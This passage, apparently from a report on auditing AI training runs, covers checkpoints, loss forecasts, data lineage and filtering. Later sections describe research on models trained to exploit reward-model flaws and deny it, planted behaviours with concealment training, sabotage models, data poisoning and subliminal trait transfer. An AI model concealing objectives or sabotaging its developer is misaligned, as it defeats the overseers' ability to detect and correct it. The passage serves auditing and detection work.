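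One remedy is to give each checkpoint a little extra training before testing it. *ZGCM-1* (2026) did this for an open mathematics and web-search model, fine-tuning successive checkpoints on the same small set of examples. Even then, scores on the mathematics test MATH-500 rose from 35.83% at the end of pre-training to 74.12% at the end of mid-training, so the gain probably didn't come only from learning the format. But the last checkpoint went through the examples three times and the earlier ones only twice, so the paper treats the result as a sign of progress rather than a strict comparison.

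An auditor can also test checkpoints by reading the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, without asking it to write anything. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) used this method for part of its study of how models describe themselves across 66 checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo models, which let the researchers treat every checkpoint in the same way. They also published all the text the models had written, because running the same model again with the same random seed doesn't always reproduce the same output. An auditor should keep test outputs for the same reason.

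Auditors also need the right software to run old checkpoints. Apertus uses an uncommon activation function, a basic calculation in the network, and can't run on versions of the popular Transformers library earlier than 4.56.0. Its tokenizer, the program that turns text into numbers, has 131,072 entries, 47 of which the team altered. With the wrong tokenizer, the numbers would stand for different fragments of text, and a capable model could produce nonsense. Developers may also need to convert checkpoints from their training format to one that testing tools accept. If a developer keeps only the weights, an auditor may be unable to test the checkpoints properly.

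A model's checkpoints don't always form a single sequence. For Olmo 3 32B, Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training twice in parallel, with 100 billion tokens each time, and then merged the results. Merging usually means averaging the weights, so the merged model was never a step in either run. It might be able to do something that neither of the original models could, or lose an ability that one of them had. On its page for *Olmo 3 1125 32B*, Ai2 identifies each branch by including an "ingredient" as well as a step in the names of mid-training checkpoints. If a developer keeps all the ingredients and the merging recipe, an auditor can repeat the merge and compare the result with the released weights, which takes far less computing than repeating any of the training.

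Published models can also give a false idea of the training sequence. *Coopshift* (2026) compares base, fine-tuned and aligned versions from seven model families. In one family, InternLM2, the developers gave the best-known base model additional pre-training before fine-tuning it. An auditor who compared that base model with the fine-tuned version would attribute some of the effects of the additional pre-training to fine-tuning.

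### Which ten checkpoints to keep

Checkpoints are bulky, so few developers will want to keep thousands of them. Evenly spaced copies would be a poor use of ten places, because much of the early learning would fall before the first one and several of the others could come from long periods in which nothing else changed. For a run like Apertus 70B, which used five mixtures of data in turn, a better selection would be:

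| Checkpoints | Moment | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | After about 0.2% and 2% of pre-training | Dating abilities and traits that appear early |
| 4 | Just before each change of data mixture | Linking later changes to data or settings |
| 1 | End of pre-training | Separating what came from pre-training and post-training |
| 1 | After training on longer passages | Checking what this stage added |
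| 1 | After fine-tuning on examples | Separating the effects of examples and preference training |
| 1 | Released version | Confirming what users received |

If the developer ran its main safety tests on an earlier snapshot, it should keep that snapshot, even if that means dropping the one from 2%. A developer that uses a lot of reinforcement learning should keep two or three fewer snapshots from pre-training and use those places for reinforcement learning, where new skills and unwanted behaviour may both appear. If the final model was made by merging other models, the developer should keep those too, which could use up several places.

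The largest gap in this selection, between 2% of pre-training and the first change of data, covers more than 4 trillion tokens. An auditor could tell that an ability had appeared in that gap, but not when. To narrow down the timing, the developer would have to keep the full training state from the 2% mark and repeat part of the run.

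## Loss curves and the prediction of capabilities

Auditors need the weights and suitable hardware to test old checkpoints, but they can read the much smaller training log on a laptop. At each stage, the log records the software's settings and the model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text. Developers use the losses of small models to forecast the loss of a large one, so an auditor can compare the forecast with the result. Forecasting the large model's capabilities is much harder.

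### What the log contains

A typical log has entries for:

- training loss, the error on the batch the model has just processed
- validation loss, the error on a fixed set of text that the developer keeps out of training
- gradient norm, the overall size of the correction that the software calculated from the batch
- learning rate
- restarts, which may appear only as a gap in the timestamps or a repeated step number.

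Engineers usually give loss in nats per token. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. An average loss of 2.00 means the model typically assigned the right token a probability of about 14%.

An auditor can use the first loss value in a training log to check whether a run started from scratch. An untrained model assigns roughly equal probability to every token in its vocabulary. Apertus has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, so its log should begin with a loss of about 11.8, the natural logarithm of that number. If the log began at 3, either its first part would be missing or the run would have started from an already trained model.

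The rest of the log should also match the developer's account. In the log for Apertus 70B, for example, the training loss should fluctuate about 30% less from step to step once the batch size doubles, because each value then averages over twice as much text. The logged learning rate should start to fall when the team switches to its highest-quality data.

### Spikes, rollbacks and sudden drops

A spike is a brief jump in the loss, often accompanied by one in the gradient norm. An odd batch of text, a learning rate that is too high or a hardware fault can cause one. If the loss soon returns to its earlier path, the spike probably did little harm, but repeated spikes often force engineers to change something. Marin, an open AI lab that publishes accounts of its training runs, saw unstable loss between about steps 70,000 and 80,000 while training a 32-billion-parameter model. According to Google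 Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the loss rose briefly after a fix, then the spikes stopped and the model returned to its expected path within about 10 billion tokens. An auditor who saw this pattern in a log should be able to find a matching change in the code.

A rollback leaves two sets of entries for the same steps, one from the discarded stretch and one from the repeat. The records of the Apertus 8B run should contain an example from when the team abandoned its less precise number format. If a developer deleted the discarded entries, the auditor might still notice the gap in time. Loss should stay at about the same level after a restart. If it jumps, the software may have lost the optimiser's memory or its place in the data.

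A sudden drop in loss can be more worrying, because the model may have started training on text it had already seen, or someone may have swapped in the weights of a better model. Most drops have ordinary causes, though. Loss usually falls when engineers lower the learning rate, because smaller updates let the weights settle. For its 8B model, Marin alternated long periods at a high learning rate with short periods of decay, partly to measure the model's progress. A log of that run should therefore contain several planned drops.

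In the final stage of Marin's 32B run, the team lowered the learning rate and switched to better data. The training loss shifted unexpectedly because of a fault in how the software shuffled the data, and the team also discovered that a stored mathematics data set was contaminated. It cleaned the data, replaced the shuffling method and reran the stage, which then went smoothly. An auditor who saw only the loss curve might have mistaken the shuffling fault for a change of data.

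### Forecasting the loss of a large run

Loss tends to fall along a regular curve as compute increases. Developers use this to forecast a large run:

1. They train several small models using the same method as the planned run.
2. They record each model's final loss and fit a formula, or scaling law, to the results. A common one is L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where L is the loss and C the compute. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, because text is never fully predictable.
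3. They put the compute of the planned run into the formula.
4. When the run ends, they compare its loss with the forecast.

The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted this formula to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without using any results from that run, and the actual loss was very close to the prediction.

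OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from models trained with at most one thousandth of its compute. This forecast used a different formula, in which the average of −log(pass rate) falls as a power of compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the chart for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and said its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

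In the GPT-4 Technical Report, OpenAI gave the Hindsight Neglect task as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict. The model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 did well, so extending the earlier trend would have given the wrong prediction.

Outsiders couldn't use these forecasts to audit GPT-4 because OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute and data, and its charts give compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. More recent forecasts are easier to check. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* describes a family of Marin models, the largest of which has 25 billion parameters. Marin registered a forecast of that model's final loss in advance, based on 300 times less compute, and the forecast was accurate to within 0.2%. Marin has also released the small models, so other researchers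 can refit the curve.

One reason a forecast can fail is that its formula leaves out the floor, the loss that would remain however far training was scaled up. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) found that a formula without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for a model with 12 billion parameters. An auditor who relied on that formula would have concluded that a normal run had gone badly.

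Poor tuning of the small models can also make a forecast wrong. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters and varied how many combinations of settings they tried at each size. They found no scaling law with four combinations, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Bad settings harm small models most, so a developer that tunes them carelessly tends to get a curve that is too steep and a forecast that is too low.

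Forecasts also become less reliable the further they extend beyond the small runs. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains how a small error in the exponent grows with that distance, and notes that a change in the data can alter the curve itself. The Apertus team's trials at 1.5 billion parameters each used about 9 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/7,500 of the compute for the 70B run. Since the trials were all the same size and length, they would supply only one point on a curve.

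If there were no small runs, an auditor can still use the early part of the main run to forecast the rest. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling* (2024) found that this generally works from about a third of the way through. The auditor should also ask for the configuration file, which records the run's settings. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), researchers gave the language model Claude Opus 5 the first 20% of a Marin run's loss curve. Its forecasts of the rest were off by an average of 0.58 with the curve alone and by 0.045 when it also had the settings. The settings probably helped in part because they include the planned learning rate, which affects how the curve ends.

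### When a run beats its forecast

An auditor should ask why a run's loss was below its forecast, although a lower loss is not suspicious in itself. Liang (2026) announced in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that Marin had registered a forecast of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters. According to a summary published with the post, the run's loss was lower.

Suppose a developer trains four small models and fits the formula L = C^(−0.1) + 1.60, with C in units of 10²⁰ operations. It then reports a main run of 10²⁴ operations.

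| Run | Compute (operations) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Small run 1 | 10¹⁹ | 2.86 |
| Small run 2 | 10²⁰ | 2.60 |
| Small run 3 | 10²¹ | 2.39 |
| Small run 4 | 10²² | 2.23 |
| Main run, forecast | 10²⁴ | 2.00 |
| Main run, reported | 10²⁴ | 1.90 |

A changed tokenizer is the easiest explanation to check. If the new tokenizer cuts text into smaller pieces, each piece is easier to predict and the loss per token falls, even if the model is no better. For example, if a token covered 4.0 characters on average in the small runs and 3.8 in the main run, the forecast is 2.00 ÷ 4.0 = 0.50 nats per character and the result is 1.90 ÷ 3.8 = 0.50, so the gap disappears. Auditors should ask for loss per character or per byte whenever the tokenizer might have changed.

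Better data could also explain why the main run fell below the curve. The auditor could ask the developer to repeat small run 3 with the main run's data, which would take a thousandth of the main run's compute. If the repeated run also fell clearly below the curve, the data would be a likely cause. The developer would need to use the same validation text for both runs, since training loss can be lower just because the training text is easier to predict.

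If the validation text leaked into the training data, the model would predict that text better than similar text it had never seen. An auditor could check for this by comparing the model's loss on the validation text with its loss on new documents written after the training data was gathered. The new documents should be of the same kind, since code, for instance, is usually easier to predict than prose.

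Undeclared training is harder to detect. On this curve, a loss of 1.90 would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, or 17 times the declared compute. That much extra compute should be visible in the compute records, unless the developer started from another model's weights or used hardware the auditor doesn't know about. A smaller amount could easily go unnoticed in the loss. With 60% more compute than declared, the loss would have been about 1.98, only 1% below the forecast. Even with a forecast as accurate as Delphi's, which had an error of 0.2%, about 11% more compute could go undetected. The scheduler's log is therefore much better evidence of undeclared training than the loss curve.

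### Sudden jumps in ability

Auditors usually care less about a model's loss than about what the model can do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If dangerous abilities appeared this way, a developer could forecast loss perfectly and still get no warning of them.

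Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most apparent jumps in capability come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. At p = 0.5 that is 0.1%, so a test with 100 questions would probably record a score of zero. At 0.9 it is 35%, and at 0.99 it is 90%. Steady improvement at predicting tokens can therefore look like a sudden jump in the test score.

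"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether sudden jumps in capability come from the way answers are scored, using arithmetic problems and the GPT-3 family of models. When the score counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jumps turned into steady progress. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. The paper also examines claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92% of them appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

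Later work found jumps that this argument doesn't explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice tests using the probability the model assigned to the right answer. Scores still stayed flat until the pre-training loss fell below a certain level, and then rose. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition with different random seeds. Even on a continuous measure of error, the results fell into clusters of runs that had learned the skill and runs that had not. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several statistics changed abruptly at the same point in training, while the ordinary loss curve showed no sign of the change.

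*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps. It makes sense for an auditor to ask for both the all-or-nothing scores and the probabilities behind them. The all-or-nothing scores may be closer to the actual risk, since a program with one wrong line often won't run. The probabilities can give earlier warning that a model is getting close to a capability.

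### From loss to test scores

Many forecasts of a model's abilities have two stages. The developer first forecasts the loss from compute, as above, then uses smaller models to fit a formula that relates loss to the score on a particular test. Delphi's forecasts for MMLU (general knowledge), HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K (school mathematics) also have two stages. Errors from the first stage carry over into the second.

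The second stage often fails. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed 46 tests from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to use or followed no trend.

They also found that the choice of validation text could reverse a result. When they compared models trained on two collections of web data, using a reading test called CoQA, the collection that looked better depended on whether they measured loss on ordinary web text or on computer code. A developer could therefore defend its choice of data by picking the validation set that favored it. Their figures come from two existing projects, so the share of predictable tests could differ elsewhere, and they expect that better methods might increase it.

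Later work by Lourie and colleagues on small models gives more reason for optimism when models learn from the same data. It relies on earlier evidence that such models have about the same abilities if they have the same loss, even if their size or design differs. Their own comparison of two designs on a few simple tests fitted this pattern. An auditor could therefore put some trust in a loss-based forecast if the small models and the large one were trained on the same data. However, developers often improve their data between the small runs and the final one, and this evidence then no longer supports the forecast.

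Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes this to the probability that models give to the wrong options. A model can become more confident in the right answer and still get the question wrong because its confidence in a wrong answer has risen faster.

Some researchers think the two-stage method is the problem. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, forecast test accuracy directly from compute. With a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, a simple formula fit accuracy on several popular tests well, and they report that it extrapolates better than the two-stage method. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a small neural network instead of a formula to forecast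 accuracy from a model's earlier test scores and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error was 2.04 percentage points across 66 tests. To use it, an auditor would need much more than the single average loss that most logs record.

### Reward curves in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the useful curve is usually the reward, such as the share of problems the model solves. This can't keep rising forever, so a formula for it needs a ceiling. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used

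R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

where R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B the steepness of the curve. They held back 1,000 mathematics problems from training and had the model try each one 16 times at every hundredth step.

The largest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to its first 50,000 GPU hours and extended to 100,000 closely matched the later results. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so an auditor shouldn't give much weight to a smaller difference between ceilings.

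Khatri and colleagues forecast over a much shorter range than OpenAI did. They extrapolated to twice the compute, while GPT-4 used at least 10,000 times as much compute as the models behind its loss forecast. OpenAI also predicted a large model's loss from small models, whereas Khatri and colleagues predicted the rest of a run from its beginning. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found such forecasts reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics but more variable in coding and planning. It also notes that many runs stop long before the reward levels off, so their data contain little information about the reward's ceiling.

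Small technical changes can substantially raise or lower the ceiling of a reward curve. In one experiment by Khatri and colleagues, using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. If a reward curve suddenly becomes steeper, the auditor should check the code history before suspecting new data or a changed grader.

Reward on training problems is also an imperfect measure of general ability. In runs with small batches, scores on separate tests stopped improving early, while the pass rate kept rising on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. An auditor who saw only the reward curve would have overestimated the model's progress.

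### Why the date of a forecast matters

A developer that already knows the result can produce an impressive forecast by leaving out small runs that don't fit, adding or removing the floor, or changing the validation text. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same formula to separate samples of small runs, the curves agreed near the data but had very different floors. Someone who knew the final loss could choose the curve that happened to reach it. A developer could also choose which tests to report. If it reported only the 18 predictable tests out of the 46 in the 2025 study, its forecasts would look almost perfect.

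A forecast recorded before the run rules out most of this, as long as somebody else can confirm the date. OpenAI says that it registered its HumanEval forecasts before training ended, but not where, so readers have to take its word for it. It also said that it planned to register forecasts of various capabilities before future large runs. To make such a forecast useful to an auditor, the developer should record:

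- the results of all the small runs, including the ones it left out of the fit
- the formula and the margin of error
- the planned compute, data and tokenizer
- the validation text and the list of tests.

It could keep the file private until after the run and give the auditor only its hash beforehand, as proof against later edits.

If the final loss matches the forecast the developer registered, the developer probably used roughly the compute, data and settings it declared, although other combinations could give the same loss. The match is weak evidence about the model's abilities unless the developer registered forecasts for those too. A dishonest developer could invent a log that follows its forecast, so the auditor should run the finished model on the validation text to check the log's last entry.

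## Data lineage from source to training order

An auditor needs the data lineage to tell which texts a model learned from, because a loss curve can't show this. The lineage records where the training data came from and what the developer did to it before the model trained on it. With a complete lineage, an auditor could pick any document and find out whether the model trained on it, in what form, how often and at which step.

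### Following one document

Suppose a website published an English page in 2019 explaining how companies make vaccines. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, saved a copy, and the page ended up in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages that the Apertus team used. From there, it would go through the following steps:

| Step | What happens to the page | Records an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
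| Collection | The archive saves the page and software extracts the text | Web address, date of the copy, dataset version, hash of the text |
| Consent | The team deletes the page if the site blocks AI crawlers | The site's robots.txt file and its date, list of crawler names |
| Filtering | Software masks personal details and removes pages with bad scores | Filter code and version, cut-off scores, hash of the new text |
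| Deduplication | Software removes extra copies | Matching rule, list of the copies it removed |
| Mixing | The team decides how much each source contributes | Weight of each source, steps at which the weights changed |
| Ordering | Software shuffles the documents and cuts them into passages | Random seed, data-loading code, log of batches |

If the developer had licensed the page instead of crawling it, a contract and a delivery record would replace the first two rows.

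The page needs two hashes because filtering can change its text. Hernández-Cano and colleagues replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers. If the vaccine page included a contact email address, its hash after this step would not match the hash of the archived copy. An auditor could connect the two versions only if the developer had recorded both hashes together.

Auditors also need the exact cut-off scores. The Apertus team trained a toxicity classifier for each of nine languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language. It published the classifiers, so an auditor can score the vaccine page. But to tell whether the filter removed that page, the auditor needs the English cut-off, which depends on the scores of all the English documents in the collection.

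The same page can also reach the model through two overlapping collections, FineWeb-Edu and FineWeb-HQ. The team applied the toxicity filter to FineWeb, the source of FineWeb-HQ, but not to FineWeb-Edu, because an educational filter had already selected FineWeb-Edu's pages. If the classifier wrongly marked the vaccine page as toxic, the team could have deleted the FineWeb-HQ copy and kept the FineWeb-Edu copy. If it didn't, the model could have trained on the page twice in the second stage, which used both collections. Removing duplicates within each collection would not prevent this. Some repetition is deliberate. For example, the team used its best code files twice in the final stage.

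The manifest can list a document that the model was never trained on. The sources for the first stage of Apertus training held about 8.6 trillion tokens, but the 70B model trained on only about 5 trillion of them before the team changed the mixture. If the software drew evenly from the sources, the vaccine page had about a 58% chance of being used in that stage.

To find out whether the page was used, the auditor has to reconstruct the training order from the random seed and the data-loading code. The Apertus team changed the seed at the start of the third, fourth and fifth stages to reshuffle the data, so the auditor needs more than one seed. The training software also kept one running count of samples across all mixtures, so the team had to reset the software's position in the data when the mixture changed. An auditor who missed one of these changes would match the wrong texts to every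 later step in that stage.

Some entries in a manifest need an explanation as well as a hash. The Apertus team added a small amount of synthetic text to study data poisoning, in which someone plants training text to corrupt a model. An auditor who found this text without a note explaining its purpose might reasonably suspect sabotage.

### Finding test questions

Removing benchmark questions barely changed the scores in the Apertus team's trial, so an auditor has to repeat the search on the data itself. The team's method for its post-training examples works like this:

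1. Software looks for any sequence of eight tokens that appears in both a training example and a test question.
2. When it finds one, it compares the two texts in full and marks every stretch they share, ignoring stretches shorter than five tokens.
3. If the shared stretches add up to more than half the length of the test question, the team removes the training example.

A search for overlapping tokens found hundreds of test questions that were in the training data in another language. One was a fraction to simplify, with instructions in English in the training data and in Urdu in the test. Because the formula was the same, 62% of the text matched. Comparing hashes would have missed this question because the two texts were not identical. The token search would probably miss a translated question written entirely in prose, since the two versions would share far fewer tokens.

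To repeat a developer's search for test questions in the training data, an auditor needs the training examples, the tokenizer, the match thresholds and the versions of the tests. The developer should also keep the data after release. Otherwise, nobody can check it for questions from a test that the developer hadn't thought to search for.

### Checking that hazardous text was removed

A developer may claim that its model is safer because it removed dangerous material before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) noted that several frontier developers had mentioned such filtering, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged the result.

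To find out what filtering can achieve, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their filter worked in two stages:

1. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, picked out key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Software then flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms.
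2. A smaller model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, read the flagged documents and decided which to remove.

The strict version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed everything the software flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training. It would probably have removed the vaccine page, since "pathogen" was one of the terms. The second stage was meant to keep harmless pages like this one. When the researchers used it on the last 50 billion tokens, the share of documents removed fell from 9.36% to 4.96%. The whole filtering process took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

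The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about the removed subject. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, more than ten times as many as models whose knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after pre-training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid the suppression, but it didn't restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

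An auditor could use the same kind of fine-tuning to check a developer's claim. If the model regained the knowledge within a few hundred steps, the filter probably missed a lot of text, or the developer never ran it on all the data. If it didn't, the auditor should still run the filter on a sample of the final training data, because the fine-tuning may have been too weak. The auditor should also read some of the removed documents to see what else the filter caught. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but withheld the removed documents as a precaution, so an auditor would need private access to documents like these.

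The filtered models could still answer questions about the removed subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer, and no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. The models were small, and the tests measured knowledge related to biological weapons rather than the ability to make them.

Filtering may also work only for precise knowledge. Other researchers removed toxic text and found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered models. Proof that a developer removed toxic text is therefore weak evidence that its model will behave well.

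### Descent from another model

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. For the preference stage of Apertus, for example, five Llama and Qwen models wrote answers to the prompts. Auditors need to know which models wrote such text, because a model can pass on traits through text even when nobody can see those traits in it.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025, in experiments on what they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up:

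1. The researchers told one model, the teacher, to show a trait such as an obsession with cats.
2. They had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". The results did not mention cats.
3. They fine-tuned another model, the student, on these numbers.
4. They asked the student about its preferences. It sometimes named cats as its favourite animal, in answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

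The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 family models. Cloud and colleagues also found it in a small Qwen model, and another team found it in a small Gemma model.

An auditor who read the student's training data would see only numbers, and a filter that searched for cats would find nothing to remove. The best warning would be a record of which model wrote the numbers and what instructions it was given. The auditor could then test the teacher for unwanted traits and check whether the student shared them. The record should give the exact version of both models, since the transfer may depend on how closely they are related. It should also describe the training method, because the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. If that is right, the same data could be less risky in a run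 that adjusts all the weights.

Developers may have good reasons to remove the few visible clues to a text's author. The Apertus team searched its post-training data for names such as "OpenAI" and "Anthropic" and removed them, partly so that the model wouldn't misidentify its developer. An auditor then depends even more on the developer's record of where each example came from.

### Searching for a hidden objective

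In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover what a model had been trained to conceal by having four teams investigate a model with a hidden objective. Training had taught the model to exploit flaws in reward models, the graders that imitate human preferences, and to hide that it did so. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, a team with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only send the model prompts did not.

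This comparison doesn't separate the value of the data from the value of the weights, because the losing team had neither. An automated version of the game suggests that both matter. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found that the keys to winning were tools for examining the model's internals and semantic search of the training data, which finds passages by meaning rather than exact wording.

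How the objective was planted helps explain why searching works. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as rewarding film recommendations and needless decimal places. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, and finally to deny doing so.

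Before the last stage of training, an automated interrogator could get the model to reveal its objective. Afterwards, the model almost never revealed it, even when the interrogator had already been given the objective. But the training documents still described the biases openly. An auditor who noticed the model recommending films for no reason could search the training data for that behavior and find documents explaining it.

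Training examples that only demonstrate a behaviour give an auditor less to search for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models, training some on descriptions of the behaviour and others on example conversations. They had an AI agent investigate each model without access to its training data. With ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best extra tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Most of the improvement came from models trained on descriptions. It largely disappeared for models trained on example conversations that then received the stronger of two kinds of concealment training.

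The training data would have made these harder cases much easier. Each of these models learned its behaviour from 3,000 demonstrations mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. An auditor who read ten at random would almost certainly see at least one demonstration, though a subtle one might not stand out. The demonstrations could be much harder to find in a real run. If a developer mixed 3,000 of them into the roughly 4.2 million fine-tuning examples for Apertus, they would make up 0.07% of the data, and an auditor who read 1,000 examples would have only about an even chance of seeing one. It would be better to test the model for odd behaviour first, then search the data for examples of it.

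Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the methods that Anthropic uses to audit its models before release. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The three models had not been trained to hide their behaviour, and models that don't hide it are easier to catch.

### Tracing an output to training text

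An auditor can also start with something a model wrote and look for matching text in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace, which can search trillions of tokens this way. It relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the training text, sorted by the text that follows each one. Each comparison in a lookup halves the part of the list left to search, so finding a phrase in a collection the size of Apertus's 15 trillion tokens would take about 44 comparisons.

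The tool works as follows:

1. It splits the model's answer into tokens.
2. Starting from each word, it finds the longest sequence that appears word for word in the training data.
3. It discards any match that is part of a longer one.
4. It retrieves the documents containing the remaining matches and ranks them by relevance.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* gives an example in which a model wrote a short biography of the singer Celine Dion. The biography included the phrase "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began", which was also in the training data, but the model may have learned where Dion was born from other pages.

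Small changes in wording can hide the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code in which the researchers had renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on seven-token passages, which seldom contained a renamed item. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below another method at ranking the true source near the top, because renaming broke long matches into short ones that many documents shared. Goldfish loss would cause a similar problem for Apertus, since it makes the model less likely to repeat long passages exactly.

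Other tools are designed to find the training examples that caused an output, whether or not the wording matches. *TRAK* (2023) tested one such tool on a language model fine-tuned on a set of abstracts. The paper identified facts the model could produce only after fine-tuning, then checked whether the tool could find the abstracts that expressed them. This test is indirect, because the model didn't necessarily learn a fact from an abstract that expresses it.

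A list of training sources can suggest causes of a model's behaviour, but the auditor has to test them. Retraining the model with the data changed, as Biderman and colleagues did with Pythia, gives stronger evidence than the list alone. O'Brien and colleagues could attribute gaps in their models' knowledge to data filtering because they also trained a model on the unfiltered data.

### Changed pages, wrong licences and missing data

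Web pages and their crawling permissions change, so an auditor can't check a data set just by revisiting the addresses in it. The Apertus team treated a site as usable if it couldn't get the site's robots.txt file in January 2025. If a site was offline that month but blocks AI crawlers today, the team's use of it could look like a violation. To check, the auditor would need the team's saved robots.txt files and a list of the sites it couldn't reach.

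The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces the origins and licences of AI data sets, has found that the licences are often mislabelled. One cause is that people combine several data sets and release the result under a new licence that the original licences don't allow. The Apertus team found a few such cases when it checked the parts of its combined post-training sets, and excluded them.

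Versions of a dataset that share a name can have different licences. The team used a version of Flan, a collection of task examples, that the Data Provenance Initiative had filtered for commercial use, but removed another version from its preference data because the licence was too restrictive. An auditor therefore needs the licence of each part of the data and the date the developer checked it.

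Developers have a reason to accept doubtful licence labels, because removing data can lower a model's scores. When the Apertus team removed fine-tuning examples with unsuitable licences in a trial on the 8B model, one score on a general-knowledge test fell from 0.513 to 0.253.

The hardest claim to check is that a developer used only the data it listed, because it can leave a source out of a manifest without creating a visible gap. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national trust that would license training data to AI companies, and notes that the trust would need a way to verify that they used only its data. Statistical tests can support a claim that a developer used the data it listed, but ruling out additional data is much harder.

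A log with a hash for every batch would help auditors check for undeclared data. If the log covered all 1.1 million steps of a run like Apertus 70B, and the number of steps agreed with the compute records, the run could have included little undeclared data unless the developer had forged the log. But the developer could still have started from a model already trained on other data, or trained the model further afterwards without recording it.

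## Hyperparameters, code versions and experiment tracking

A log of training data covers one run, but a released model often comes from several, with later runs starting from weights that earlier ones produced. Developers commonly organise their runs with an experiment tracker, software that stores settings, code versions and results under a separate identifier for each run. An auditor can use the tracker to trace a model back through its runs and to look for runs the developer hasn't mentioned.

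### What a tracker stores

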